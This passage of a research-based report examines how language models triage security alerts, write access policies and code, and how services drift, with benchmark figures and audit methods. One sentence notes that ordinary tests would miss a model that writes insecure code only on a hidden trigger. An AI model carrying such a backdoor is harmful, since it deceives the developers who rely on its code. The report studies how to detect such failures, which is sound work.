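A bank can measure over-reliance by adding known laundering cases to its reviewers' queue. Half the reviewers would see each case with a recommendation to dismiss it and a plausible reason, and the other half would see it with no recommendation. The difference in how many cases the two groups catch measures the harm done by the wrong advice. If the difference is large, the bank could have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with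 Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiment with planted misinformation, the people who relied least on the misinformation tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking the model's answer, while the most reliant kept going back to that answer.

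## Closing security alerts

Security teams also use models to close alerts, and a model can be very accurate while missing a large share of the attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which tests whether models can do the work of a junior security analyst. On one set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 judged 34 correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%, but the alert it got wrong was one of the five real attacks in the set.

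| Model | Attacks caught, out of 5 | Harmless alerts recognised, out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 30 | 97.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4 | 27 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 26 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 14 | 51.4% |

All four models caught four of the five attacks, so the large differences in accuracy come entirely from the harmless alerts. With so few attacks, the exact 95% interval for recall runs from 28% to 99.5%. On a second set of 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, GPT-5 was again the most accurate, at 98% compared with 96% for Claude, but it missed two attacks and Claude missed none.

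Some published tests are even smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six invented alerts. The rule-based system's scores in the same test imply that four of the six alerts were attacks. An agent that catches four out of four attacks could still have a true miss rate as high as 53%.

SIABench also makes the task easier than real triage in one respect. Each model received the alert together with a recording of the network traffic that contained the evidence, whereas a working analyst has to find that evidence first.

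### First-level triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software collects their logs in one searchable database. Detection rules raise an alert when the logs match a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. In first-level triage, a junior analyst searches the logs for related activity, then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague.

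*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes security operations centres that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites industry reports that put the share of false alarms at 40% to 45% and an academic study that puts it near 99%. Many of these false alarms correctly match a pattern, but the activity behind them is normal for that organisation.

Vendors now sell software that takes over this first step. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a product that classifies alerts and closes the false alarms. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports on customer trials of software from another vendor, Stellar Cyber. The software closed 8,047 alerts on its own, 64% of its verdicts, and analysts and the software agreed 99.7% of the time. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 12,600 verdicts, they disagreed on about 38. An agreement rate can't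 show whether those 38 were attacks the software closed or harmless alerts it escalated.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the model has to find the evidence itself. They replayed four days of company logs from a public dataset of staged attacks through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity.

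The model starts with one alert and can search the surrounding logs, for example by computer, user name or time. It then closes or escalates the alert and gives a reason. The researchers compared five common ways of organising this work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table gives the results, including some counts calculated from the paper's scores.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts caught, out of 225 | Missed | False alarms |
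|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 134 | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one after seeing the last result | 109 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 103 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 110 | 51.1% | 65 |
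| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 67 | 70.2% | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best, and it used less than a sixth as much text as Chain-of-Verification, which did worst. Direct-Prompt still missed 91 attack alerts, though only one of its 135 escalations was a false alarm.

The approaches often missed different attack alerts. Only 32 were caught by all five approaches, and 26 were missed by all five. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 199 attack alerts, or 88%, but would also escalate 143 harmless ones.

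Wei and colleagues use a similar policy in a system that runs separate checks for things like unusual logins and new user accounts, and escalates an alert if any check does. On investigations from working SOCs, its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 78%, compared with 66% for a single agent with the same tools. Their main results don't include recall, which could be anywhere from 64% to 100% with an F1 of 78%.

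### Why the models closed attack alerts

The test software logged every search and its result, so Tsegai and colleagues could examine how each of the 6,235 investigations led to its verdict. They found three patterns.

**The models treated an empty search as a sign of safety.** ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing.

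An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. An attacker looking for hidden pages on a website may try thousands of addresses, once each. If the model searches the logs for the page address in the alert, it finds no other requests. Searching for requests from the attacker's computer would show the whole scan.

Across the five approaches, the models closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so in this test finding no records was not evidence that an alert was harmless. When at least one search had returned something, about 9% of the closed alerts were attacks.

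These figures don't prove that the empty searches caused the misses, since alerts with few related records may be harder to judge anyway. An auditor could check by taking investigations that ended in a correct escalation and rerunning them with the search results withheld. If the model then closes the alerts without noting that evidence is missing, the empty results are probably the cause.

**Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected.** Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. In 74 of those changes, the model had found no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong. It did more harm to security because it cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

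**The models required no stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one.** An escalated alert gets a second look and a closed one usually doesn't, so a careful analyst would search longer before closing. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. Four of the approaches had found less before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before it closed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one.

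### A redesign that makes closing harder

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that splits the work into four roles, three performed by a language model and one by ordinary software.

1. The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. It adds each result to a permanent record and marks whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
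3. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge gives the final verdict or asks for another round of searching, up to three rounds in total.

The Judge may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. To close an alert, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. The instructions state that finding nothing in a search isn't enough by itself and that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert.

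In one example, an email account had seven logins in three minutes, and the Strategist proposed escalating the alert. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no connections from outside the company, which fits an email program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly as much as Chain-of-Verification.

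AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. That isn't much extra work, because attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample and only 12 of the 230 escalations were false alarms. False alarms would make up a larger share of escalations in a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer. If ten alerts in 10,000 came from attacks and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would escalate nearly all ten, along with about 117 harmless alerts.

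### How much of the improvement came from the debate

The Adversary and the Judge did not reduce misses in the main test. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never changed a proposed closure to an escalation, and it never triggered a second round. The Strategist had therefore already proposed to escalate all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught.

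A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, gave similar results. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 attacks. Adding the other two roles reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. A firm that mainly wants to miss fewer attacks might get most of the benefit from a single investigator with better instructions and a record that separates searches that found nothing from searches that failed.

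The choice of model matters more. On those 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's scores, catching 93% of the attack alerts. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 61%, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%. A firm that keeps the design but switches to a cheaper model can't assume the miss rate will stay low.

### Two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts

The 3.1% is probably too optimistic, because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to failures on the same 1,247 alerts they used to test it. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts, but these came from the same four days of logs.

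The attack alerts were also very similar. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225, and neither produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. Both rules respond to errors that a web server returns when someone requests pages it can't provide. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would do better than AIDA without using a model, missing only five attack alerts (2.2%) and raising no false alarms.

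AIDA's instructions also suit this kind of attack, since they tell the Strategist that the alert may be the only evidence of a scan. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two phases of web scanning but only one of the other five attack alerts. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the five include the two raised when the attacker tried to gain administrator rights, which is far more dangerous than a scan.

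The researchers also tested AIDA, with the same instructions, on a second set of logs from the same dataset family that contained different attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. This is better evidence that the design works elsewhere, although the exact interval for recall runs from 75% to almost 100%. The paper gives no results for the five earlier approaches on those logs, so we can't tell how much AIDA improved on them there.

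### A closed alert and a lost attack

Counting alerts can make triage look worse or better than it is. Direct-Prompt missed 40 of the 126 alerts raised while the attacker searched for hidden web pages but escalated the other 86, and an analyst would need only one of those to learn about the scan. But if an attack raises only one alert, closing it hides the whole attack.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts the two separately. An attack is lost in triage if detection raised at least one alert about it and the model closed every one.

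Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 35 types of log and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real incident. Ordinary software combines suspicious events into alerts. A language model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and computers involved. If the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 70%, the system closes the alert.

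The scored period of a two-day run included 73 attacks, and the detection software raised alerts about 39 of them. Triage could do nothing about the other 34. The model received 59 alerts that showed part of an attack.

| Triage by | Attack alerts closed, out of 59 | Attacks lost, out of 39 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31 | 17 (44%) | 2.7 |
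| Gemini 4 | 21 | 12 (31%) | 3.3 |
| Flash-Lite with limits on closing | 17 | 11 (28%) | 7.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms and lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that detection had found.

The last row shows why closed attack alerts and lost attacks need separate counts. Canale added a rule that let the model close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that Flash-Lite had closed, but recovered only six of the 17 lost attacks. Some of the 14 alerts belonged to attacks that analysts would have learned of anyway.

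Neither model cited an event that was missing from the alert, so a program that checks whether citations exist, like the one in Torres and colleagues' anti-money-laundering system, would have found nothing wrong with these closures. Canale also found that misleading text in logged fields made the losses worse.

### Fixed rules before the model

Canale then built a full pipeline in which fixed rules decide what the model is allowed to close.

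1. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst.
2. Software combines the remaining signals into a risk score for each person, computer or service. An alert with a score of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst without passing through the model.
3. Gemini 4 judges the other alerts and can close one only if it states at least 90% confidence.

The risk score gives more weight to signals from rules that seldom fire. If a signal has strength s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is

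w = s / (1 + f/10).

Each new signal then raises the current risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Suppose a rule that fires once a day produces a signal of strength 0.8 about an employee. Its weight is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. A second signal of the same strength, from a rule that fires ten times a day, has a weight of only 0.4. Together they give a risk of 1 − 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is enough for an alert that the model may close. Another signal with a weight of 0.4 would raise the risk to 0.90 and take the decision away from the model. (The score also fades over time, halving every six hours, and part of each signal's weight spreads to linked accounts and computers.)

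Across three simulated worlds containing 209 attacks, detection found 127, or 61%. The fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict. The other 25 depended on the model, and it lost none of them. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open, so none disappeared. Spreading risk to linked accounts provides this protection, but it also gives analysts about twice as many separate files to work through per attack.

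A model that loses none of 25 attacks could still have a true loss rate of up to about 11%. On three new worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design, the model lost four attacks, and the pipeline kept 57% at the same number of false alarms.

The better detection software contributed more to the improvement than the limits on the model did. In one simulated world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it followed the simpler detection software and 67% when it followed the better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The limits on closing saved four of 209 attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk rule before the model instead of after it changed no verdicts but saved 19% of the calls to the model.

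### Attacks that nobody had tuned the rules for

Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules, to test how the pipeline handles attacks its designer hadn't planned for. The pipeline kept 113 of the 128 attacks of familiar types (88%) but only 14 of the 81 attacks of the ten held-out types (17%). The overall 61% therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the simulation contained.

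In those three worlds, the detection rules raised no alert that reached the analysts or the model. The model lost no attacks there, so it didn't cause this gap. A SOC would not find these misses even if it reviewed every closed alert.

Unfamiliar attacks were also a problem when Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. After one round of training on labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it hadn't seen in training. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This made the model worse in all six runs, with 43% to 86% of those alerts wrongly closed. A second round of training on the labelled examples reduced the figure to 13%.

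The rewards may explain part of this. In the basic version, the model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. If it asked for a human review, it gained half a point when the alert was an attack and nothing when it was harmless. For an alert with a probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are

- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- asking for review: 0.5p.

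Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. The rewards therefore favoured closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which few security managers would accept. Canale presents this as a hypothesis. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points lowers the break-even probability to about 15%, but this change helped in one run and not in another.

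Every answer from the small models also came with 90% confidence, because all their training examples had that number. Their answers therefore always passed the confidence rule. In the full pipeline, the version with one round of training missed 15 of the 25 attacks left for it to judge.

### Weak results on real logs

Attacks are easy to detect in Canale's simulated company because every system keeps logs and the software can link each event to a person or computer. The detection methods did much worse on real data.

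One test used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a team of authorised testers attacked the network. The logs came from a single source and had nothing to link accounts to people. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the methods found the testers' activity only once, in an alert that covered 19 of the 169 recorded attack events.

Another test used detailed records from one computer in a US defence research programme. The best method detected all three labelled attacks within minutes but raised 109 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten a day, no method detected any of the attacks. Canale didn't run detectors designed specifically for this kind of data, which might do better.

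These tests covered detection, not triage by a language model, so they don't show how many attacks Gemini 4 would miss on real alerts. But they make the simulated 61% a poor forecast for any actual company. The simulation also contains about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real firm would face. With so many attacks, most of the files analysts open are about real ones. At a realistic rate, nearly all would be false alarms, even if the pipeline still raised only 5.8 a day.

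### Following a test attack from log to analyst

A SOC can measure how often it misses attacks by having its security testers run harmless simulations and tracing each one through the system. The auditor checks whether the logs recorded the simulated attack, whether a rule raised an alert, whether the model closed that alert, and whether another alert about the same attack reached an analyst. The repair depends on which step failed. If no rule raised an alert, improving the model's instructions won't help, and neither will adding a rule if the model closes the alerts it raises. Some simulations should use types of attack that weren't used to tune the rules or train the model, and the auditor should report those results separately.

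Auditors can also use the search logs to choose closures to review, in addition to the random samples that any audit of closed alerts needs. Across the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, closures with no retrieved records made up about 21% of all closures but contained 35% of the missed attack alerts. Reviewing only those closures would find misses faster than random sampling, but it would leave about two-thirds of the misses undiscovered.

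The audit should come before the SOC uses closed alerts to adjust its detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that this feedback can gradually suppress too many alerts and create blind spots that attackers control. If the model wrongly closes the same kind of attack alert for a month, the software may classify the rule as too sensitive and stop raising the alert, which would leave an auditor no closed alerts to reopen.

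## Generated code and access rules that pass their tests

Software teams use tests to decide whether AI-written code is ready to release, but a test reveals a missing security control only if someone designed it to. For example, a program that stores files without encrypting them still passes a test that only checks whether it saves and returns them correctly. Other bugs are easier to notice. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that a memory error can crash a program whatever its purpose. But whether one user may read another's record depends on a policy that the code may not contain.

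### One missing condition

Suppose an online accounting service has many client companies, and its policy lets analysts read records that belong to their own company. A model writes this rule in Cedar, a language for access rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.role == "analyst" };
```

The principal is the person making the request, and the resource is the record. The model has left out a second condition, `principal.company == resource.company`. The team runs four tests.

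| Request | Correct answer | Rule's answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme analyst reads an Acme record | Allow | Allow | Passes |
| Birch analyst reads a Birch record | Allow | Allow | Passes |
| Acme salesperson reads an Acme record | Deny | Deny | Passes |
| Acme analyst reads a Birch record | Deny | Allow | Fails |

If a rule that grants access is missing a condition, it still allows every request the correct rule would allow. Tests of permitted access therefore pass, however many the team writes. The errors are the requests that the faulty rule allows and the correct rule would deny.

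A test of forbidden access can pass even when the rule omits a condition, as the salesperson's request shows. To catch the omission, the team needs to test a request that meets every condition except the missing one. A rule with five conditions needs at least five such tests, one for each condition. An auditor can check the tests by deleting one condition at a time from a correct copy of the rule. If every test still passes after a deletion, the tests would also miss that omission in a generated rule.

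### Errors in model-written access policies

SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift* describes five kinds of error that Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple, has found in model-written policies.

- The policy omits a limit such as region, department or ownership.
- It includes the exceptions to a prohibition but not the prohibition itself.
- It uses an attribute that doesn't exist in the organisation's data.
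- It drops a time limit or an approval step, so temporary access becomes permanent.
- It confuses actions, for example by turning a restriction on deleting records into a restriction on something else.

The article doesn't report how common these errors are. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) gives some counts, but from very small samples. In that study, Claude received 372 written requirements with one simple prompt and produced 77 policies. It included the ownership condition in two of the five policies that needed one and a status condition, such as "pending", in five of nine. It wrote an active deny rule in three of eight. A policy without a deny rule may still refuse a request by default, but that default wouldn't override another rule that allows the request.

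Only three of the 77 policies failed their test of forbidden access, although 12 conditions or deny rules were missing. The way the researchers' software prepares tests may explain this. If a request that should be refused meets every condition in the generated policy, the software treats the test as faulty and changes the request. In the accounting example, it would change the Acme analyst's request for a Birch record, the only test that reveals the error. Tests of forbidden access should therefore be based on the written requirement, without reference to the generated rule.

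Frontier models also make these mistakes. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 requirements and one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 98% of the time but a fully correct policy only 34% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 31%. One requirement let finance managers issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless the request came from the company network. Writing the network exception as a separate rule is natural, but it would also let managers on the network issue payments at night.

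The researchers checked each policy with a solver, a program that analyzes all possible requests instead of a sample. A "ceiling" check proves that the policy allows nothing beyond a set limit. If the check fails, the solver can usually return a request that breaks the limit. A "floor" check proves that the policy allows everything it must. A policy can fail by being too strict, so the results don't mean that two-thirds of the policies granted excess access. An automated process produced the limits, and people and models reviewed only samples of them.

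A solver can't correct a limit that misstates the requirement. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants her band's members to be able to download her new album. If the system's data records only that someone is a "band member", a rule based on that data would admit members of any band, and so would every check. A reviewer has to catch this before anyone writes the policy. The researchers' system first asks a person or a model to approve each small part of the requirement. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, it produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

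Many software projects have no written requirements to test against. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models to infer access policies from the code, comments and documentation of 228 public projects. Other models used the same material to write test requests, in pairs that differed in one condition where possible. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. They returned the expected decision for 98% to 99.6% of requests in the policy language OpenFGA, 82% to 87% in Cedar and 76% to 80% in Rego. Most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one condition, while over a third of Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more.

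People who reviewed 390 of the tests judged 92% to 97% of them correct, depending on the language. But a condition that appears nowhere in a project's files will probably be missing from both the policy and the tests, so the tests won't detect the omission.

### How an omission gets from the planner past the reviewer

Coding tools often divide work among several AI agents with different roles, including one that reviews the result. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with one, on 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers checked the 1,030 usable runs in four steps.

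1. The code has no syntax errors.
2. It passes the available functional tests.
3. Bandit, a static analyser, finds no serious problem. (A static analyser searches code for risky patterns without running it.)
4. A formula finds no high-risk combination, such as user input in code that also runs system commands.

Code that passed the first two steps but failed either of the other two became a candidate silent failure. One researcher reviewed all 252 candidates and confirmed 170. In 39 of these, the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases and gave the same verdict in 28.

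The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents fail, because the researchers chose tasks likely to show new kinds of failure. They also didn't review code that had passed all four steps, so the count leaves out any flaw that both Bandit and the formula missed.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48%) | The agent renames variables and limits the input's length but keeps the dangerous command |
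| Introduction | 52 (31%) | The agent writes a secret key into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | The agent adds a check on file paths that an attacker can bypass |

In one case, the task was to let users read files only from a permitted folder. The planning agent listed two steps, reading the file and formatting the response, but left out the folder restriction. The engineering agent followed the plan and added the user's text to the folder path without checking it. The reviewing agent confirmed that the program matched the plan and approved it.

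Of the 115 failures in frameworks with several agents, 31 followed this pattern and another 56 began with an agent that designed the software. The reviewing agent rarely flagged the problem. But the 170 cases include only flaws that remained in the final code, so they can't show what share of flaws reviewing agents catch. An auditor could measure that by removing a security requirement from a series of plans and counting how often the reviewer notices. Giving the reviewer the original task as well as the plan might help, because the plan may omit the requirement.

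### What one sentence about SOC 2 changed

Sometimes the omission starts with the person who writes the prompt. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by the compliance software company Vanta, tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) on four programming tasks. Each model did each task once with a neutral prompt and once with an added sentence saying the data was sensitive and the work was subject to SOC 2, the security standard used in TrustBench. The researchers scored the 24 results against lists of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe specific technical measures, so the items reflect the researchers' own interpretation.

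| Task | Neutral prompt | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| File upload with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

The paper reports that the sentence raised scores by 23 to 50 percentage points, but its table includes smaller gains. Fable 5's login service scored 86% with and without the sentence.

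The researchers suggest that models add a security control without being asked when that kind of code normally includes it. Login code usually scrambles passwords before storing them, and every model did this. Securing a cloud storage folder takes four extra commands, and the upload works without them. The scores overstate the importance of some of those commands, because Amazon has encrypted new storage folders and blocked public access to them by default since 2023. Counting those defaults would raise the lowest score from 47% to 60%.

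The general sentence didn't produce every security control. None of the login services included a way to deactivate accounts, and neither of the two older models added support for a second login factor. A team that needs such controls should name them in the prompt.

The researchers' own checks also missed problems. They initially searched the first 16 programs for four kinds of insecure act and found none. All ten warnings from their scanner were false alarms. After adding five more kinds, they searched the same programs again and found three serious flaws in two of them, including a debugging console that could let an attacker run code on the server and a page that returned every stored name and email address. Both programs came from neutral prompts.

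The scanner made a different mistake with Opus 5's database configuration. Outside production, the configuration would delete a database without saving a final copy. The scanner searched for that setting as literal text, but the program computed it from another value, so the item passed. The researchers noticed only because they had started checking passed items by hand as well as failed ones. They hadn't done this fully for the first 16 programs, so some of those programs' scores may be too high.

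Each model wrote only one program for each combination of task and prompt, so differences of one or two items could be due to chance. Most of the larger gains were three to seven items, which are harder to explain by chance. The three flaws show that these models can produce such errors, but not how often they do.

### Why asking again doesn't help

A developer can catch random errors in generated code by asking the model for several versions and trusting only what they have in common, but this won't catch an error the model makes most of the time. If a model omits the company condition from the access rule in 95% of its attempts, five attempts will all omit it 77% of the time (0.95^5). If it instead includes the condition in 95% of attempts, all five will include it equally often, so the developer can't tell from agreement alone whether the rule is correct.

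Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, measured how often generated code passes functional tests but fails security tests, using 899 tasks with both kinds of test. For 11 open models, 24% to 60% of the programs that passed the functional tests failed a security test. The shares were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers tested these two on only 80 of the tasks. Some security tests also enforce a limit that isn't in the prompt, which makes the shares higher than they would be with complete instructions.

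For 86% of the insecure programs, the other samples from the same model on the same task, at the same randomness setting, were insecure too. The open models produced only three samples per task at each setting, so there were usually at most two others to compare, and more attempts might have produced a secure version. However, about 37% of all the working programs were insecure. If each program had an independent 37% chance of a flaw, two further samples would both be insecure only 14% of the time.

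Different tools can share a flaw too. In Bai and colleagues' study, 107 of the 170 failures occurred on tasks where at least three frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability. All the frameworks used the same model, so agreement among them was weak evidence that the code was safe.

The model's own uncertainty is a poor warning for a similar reason. A model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it writes, and low probabilities show that there were plausible alternatives. A flaw that the model nearly always writes the same way therefore gets high probabilities. Rahman and colleagues prove that a passage written with almost no uncertainty can carry almost no information about whether the program is secure. In their tests, uncertainty was higher for insecure programs than for secure ones 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On one benchmark, it did slightly worse than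 guessing.

### Comparing a security review with a style review

Rahman and colleagues propose using a second model to review the finished program. They remove the comments, which might claim that the code is safe, and give the reviewing model two separate instructions. One asks it to fix security problems and the other to improve readability and style. Both tell it to return the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The researchers don't let it write an answer. They calculate how likely it would be to reproduce each fragment of the original under each instruction:

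audit pressure = log(probability in the style review) − log(probability in the security review).

One program used Python's `eval` to calculate whatever expression a user typed, which could let an attacker run other code. The fragment after `eval` had a probability of 51% in the style review and below 1% in the security review, so the audit pressure was above log(51), or about 3.9. A missing check can also raise this score, because the reviewing model would have inserted new code before the next line.

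The method adds up the positive scores in each statement and uses the highest total as the program's score. Given several programs for the same task, it picks the one with the lowest score. In cases with at least one secure and one insecure program, it picked a secure program 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice and 65% for picking the program with the lowest uncertainty. The method can't help when every version has the flaw, as in most of the insecure cases.

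Asking the same reviewing model whether each program was vulnerable, yes or no, worked equally well for choosing between programs. Unlike that question, audit pressure also points to a line. In programs known to be insecure, it ranked the vulnerable statement first 58% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. But static analysers labelled the vulnerable statements, so this result mostly covers flaws that leave a visible pattern and is weaker evidence of how well audit pressure locates missing checks.

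### What the available checks catch

| Check | Measured coverage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden-access tests | Combined tests from two models exercised 71–83% of each set of policies; the share of wrong permissions caught is unknown | Conditions that nobody wrote a test for |
| Static analysis | Flagged 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones | Missing checks, which often leave no pattern to find |
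| Executed attack tests | Unknown | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for |
| Human review | Unknown | Controls that the reviewer doesn't think to look for |

The coverage of forbidden-access tests comes from Mostofa and colleagues, and the static analysis figures come from Rahman and colleagues. Static analysis that flags 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones barely distinguishes between them. At the rate in that study, about 374 of 1,000 working programs would be insecure. Static analysis would flag 56 of those and 75 of the secure ones, so a flagged program would have a 43% chance of being insecure, up from 37% before the check. On a smaller sample, with false alarms held at 12%, static analysis flagged 18% of the insecure programs, audit pressure flagged 32%, and the two together flagged 37%.

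Attack tests run the code and check what it does, so they can detect a missing control however the program is written. For example, secure password storage adds a random value to each password before scrambling it, so one test stores the same password twice and fails the program if the results match. Rahman and colleagues used such tests to decide which programs were insecure, so their study can't measure how many flaws the tests missed. Ordinary tests would also miss a model that writes insecure code only when a particular trigger appears in its prompt.

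None of these studies measured how many missing controls people find when they review code without a tool's warning. A firm could measure this by removing one control from each of several programs, much as errors were planted in the loan files. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before release, so the firm should also record how many of the altered programs nobody opened.

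## Model services that change without notice

A compliance check can pass every test before release and start missing cases months later, even though nobody at the firm has changed it. Many firms send their cases to an outside supplier's model through an API, a fixed format for requests and replies. The supplier can change almost anything on its side without changing that format.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

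Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented example, in which three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4–18 September |
| Corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | By 2 September |
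| Dropped words | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | 4–12 September |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic misrouted many more. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

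The second was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third bug affected how the software picked each fragment of text from the most probable candidates. To save time, Anthropic found these candidates with an approximate method, which sometimes left out the most probable fragment. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time.

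Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can't recover this way in a compliance check that returns a single word. If it gives "violation" a probability of 95% and the software excludes that word from the choices, the answer will probably be "compliant".

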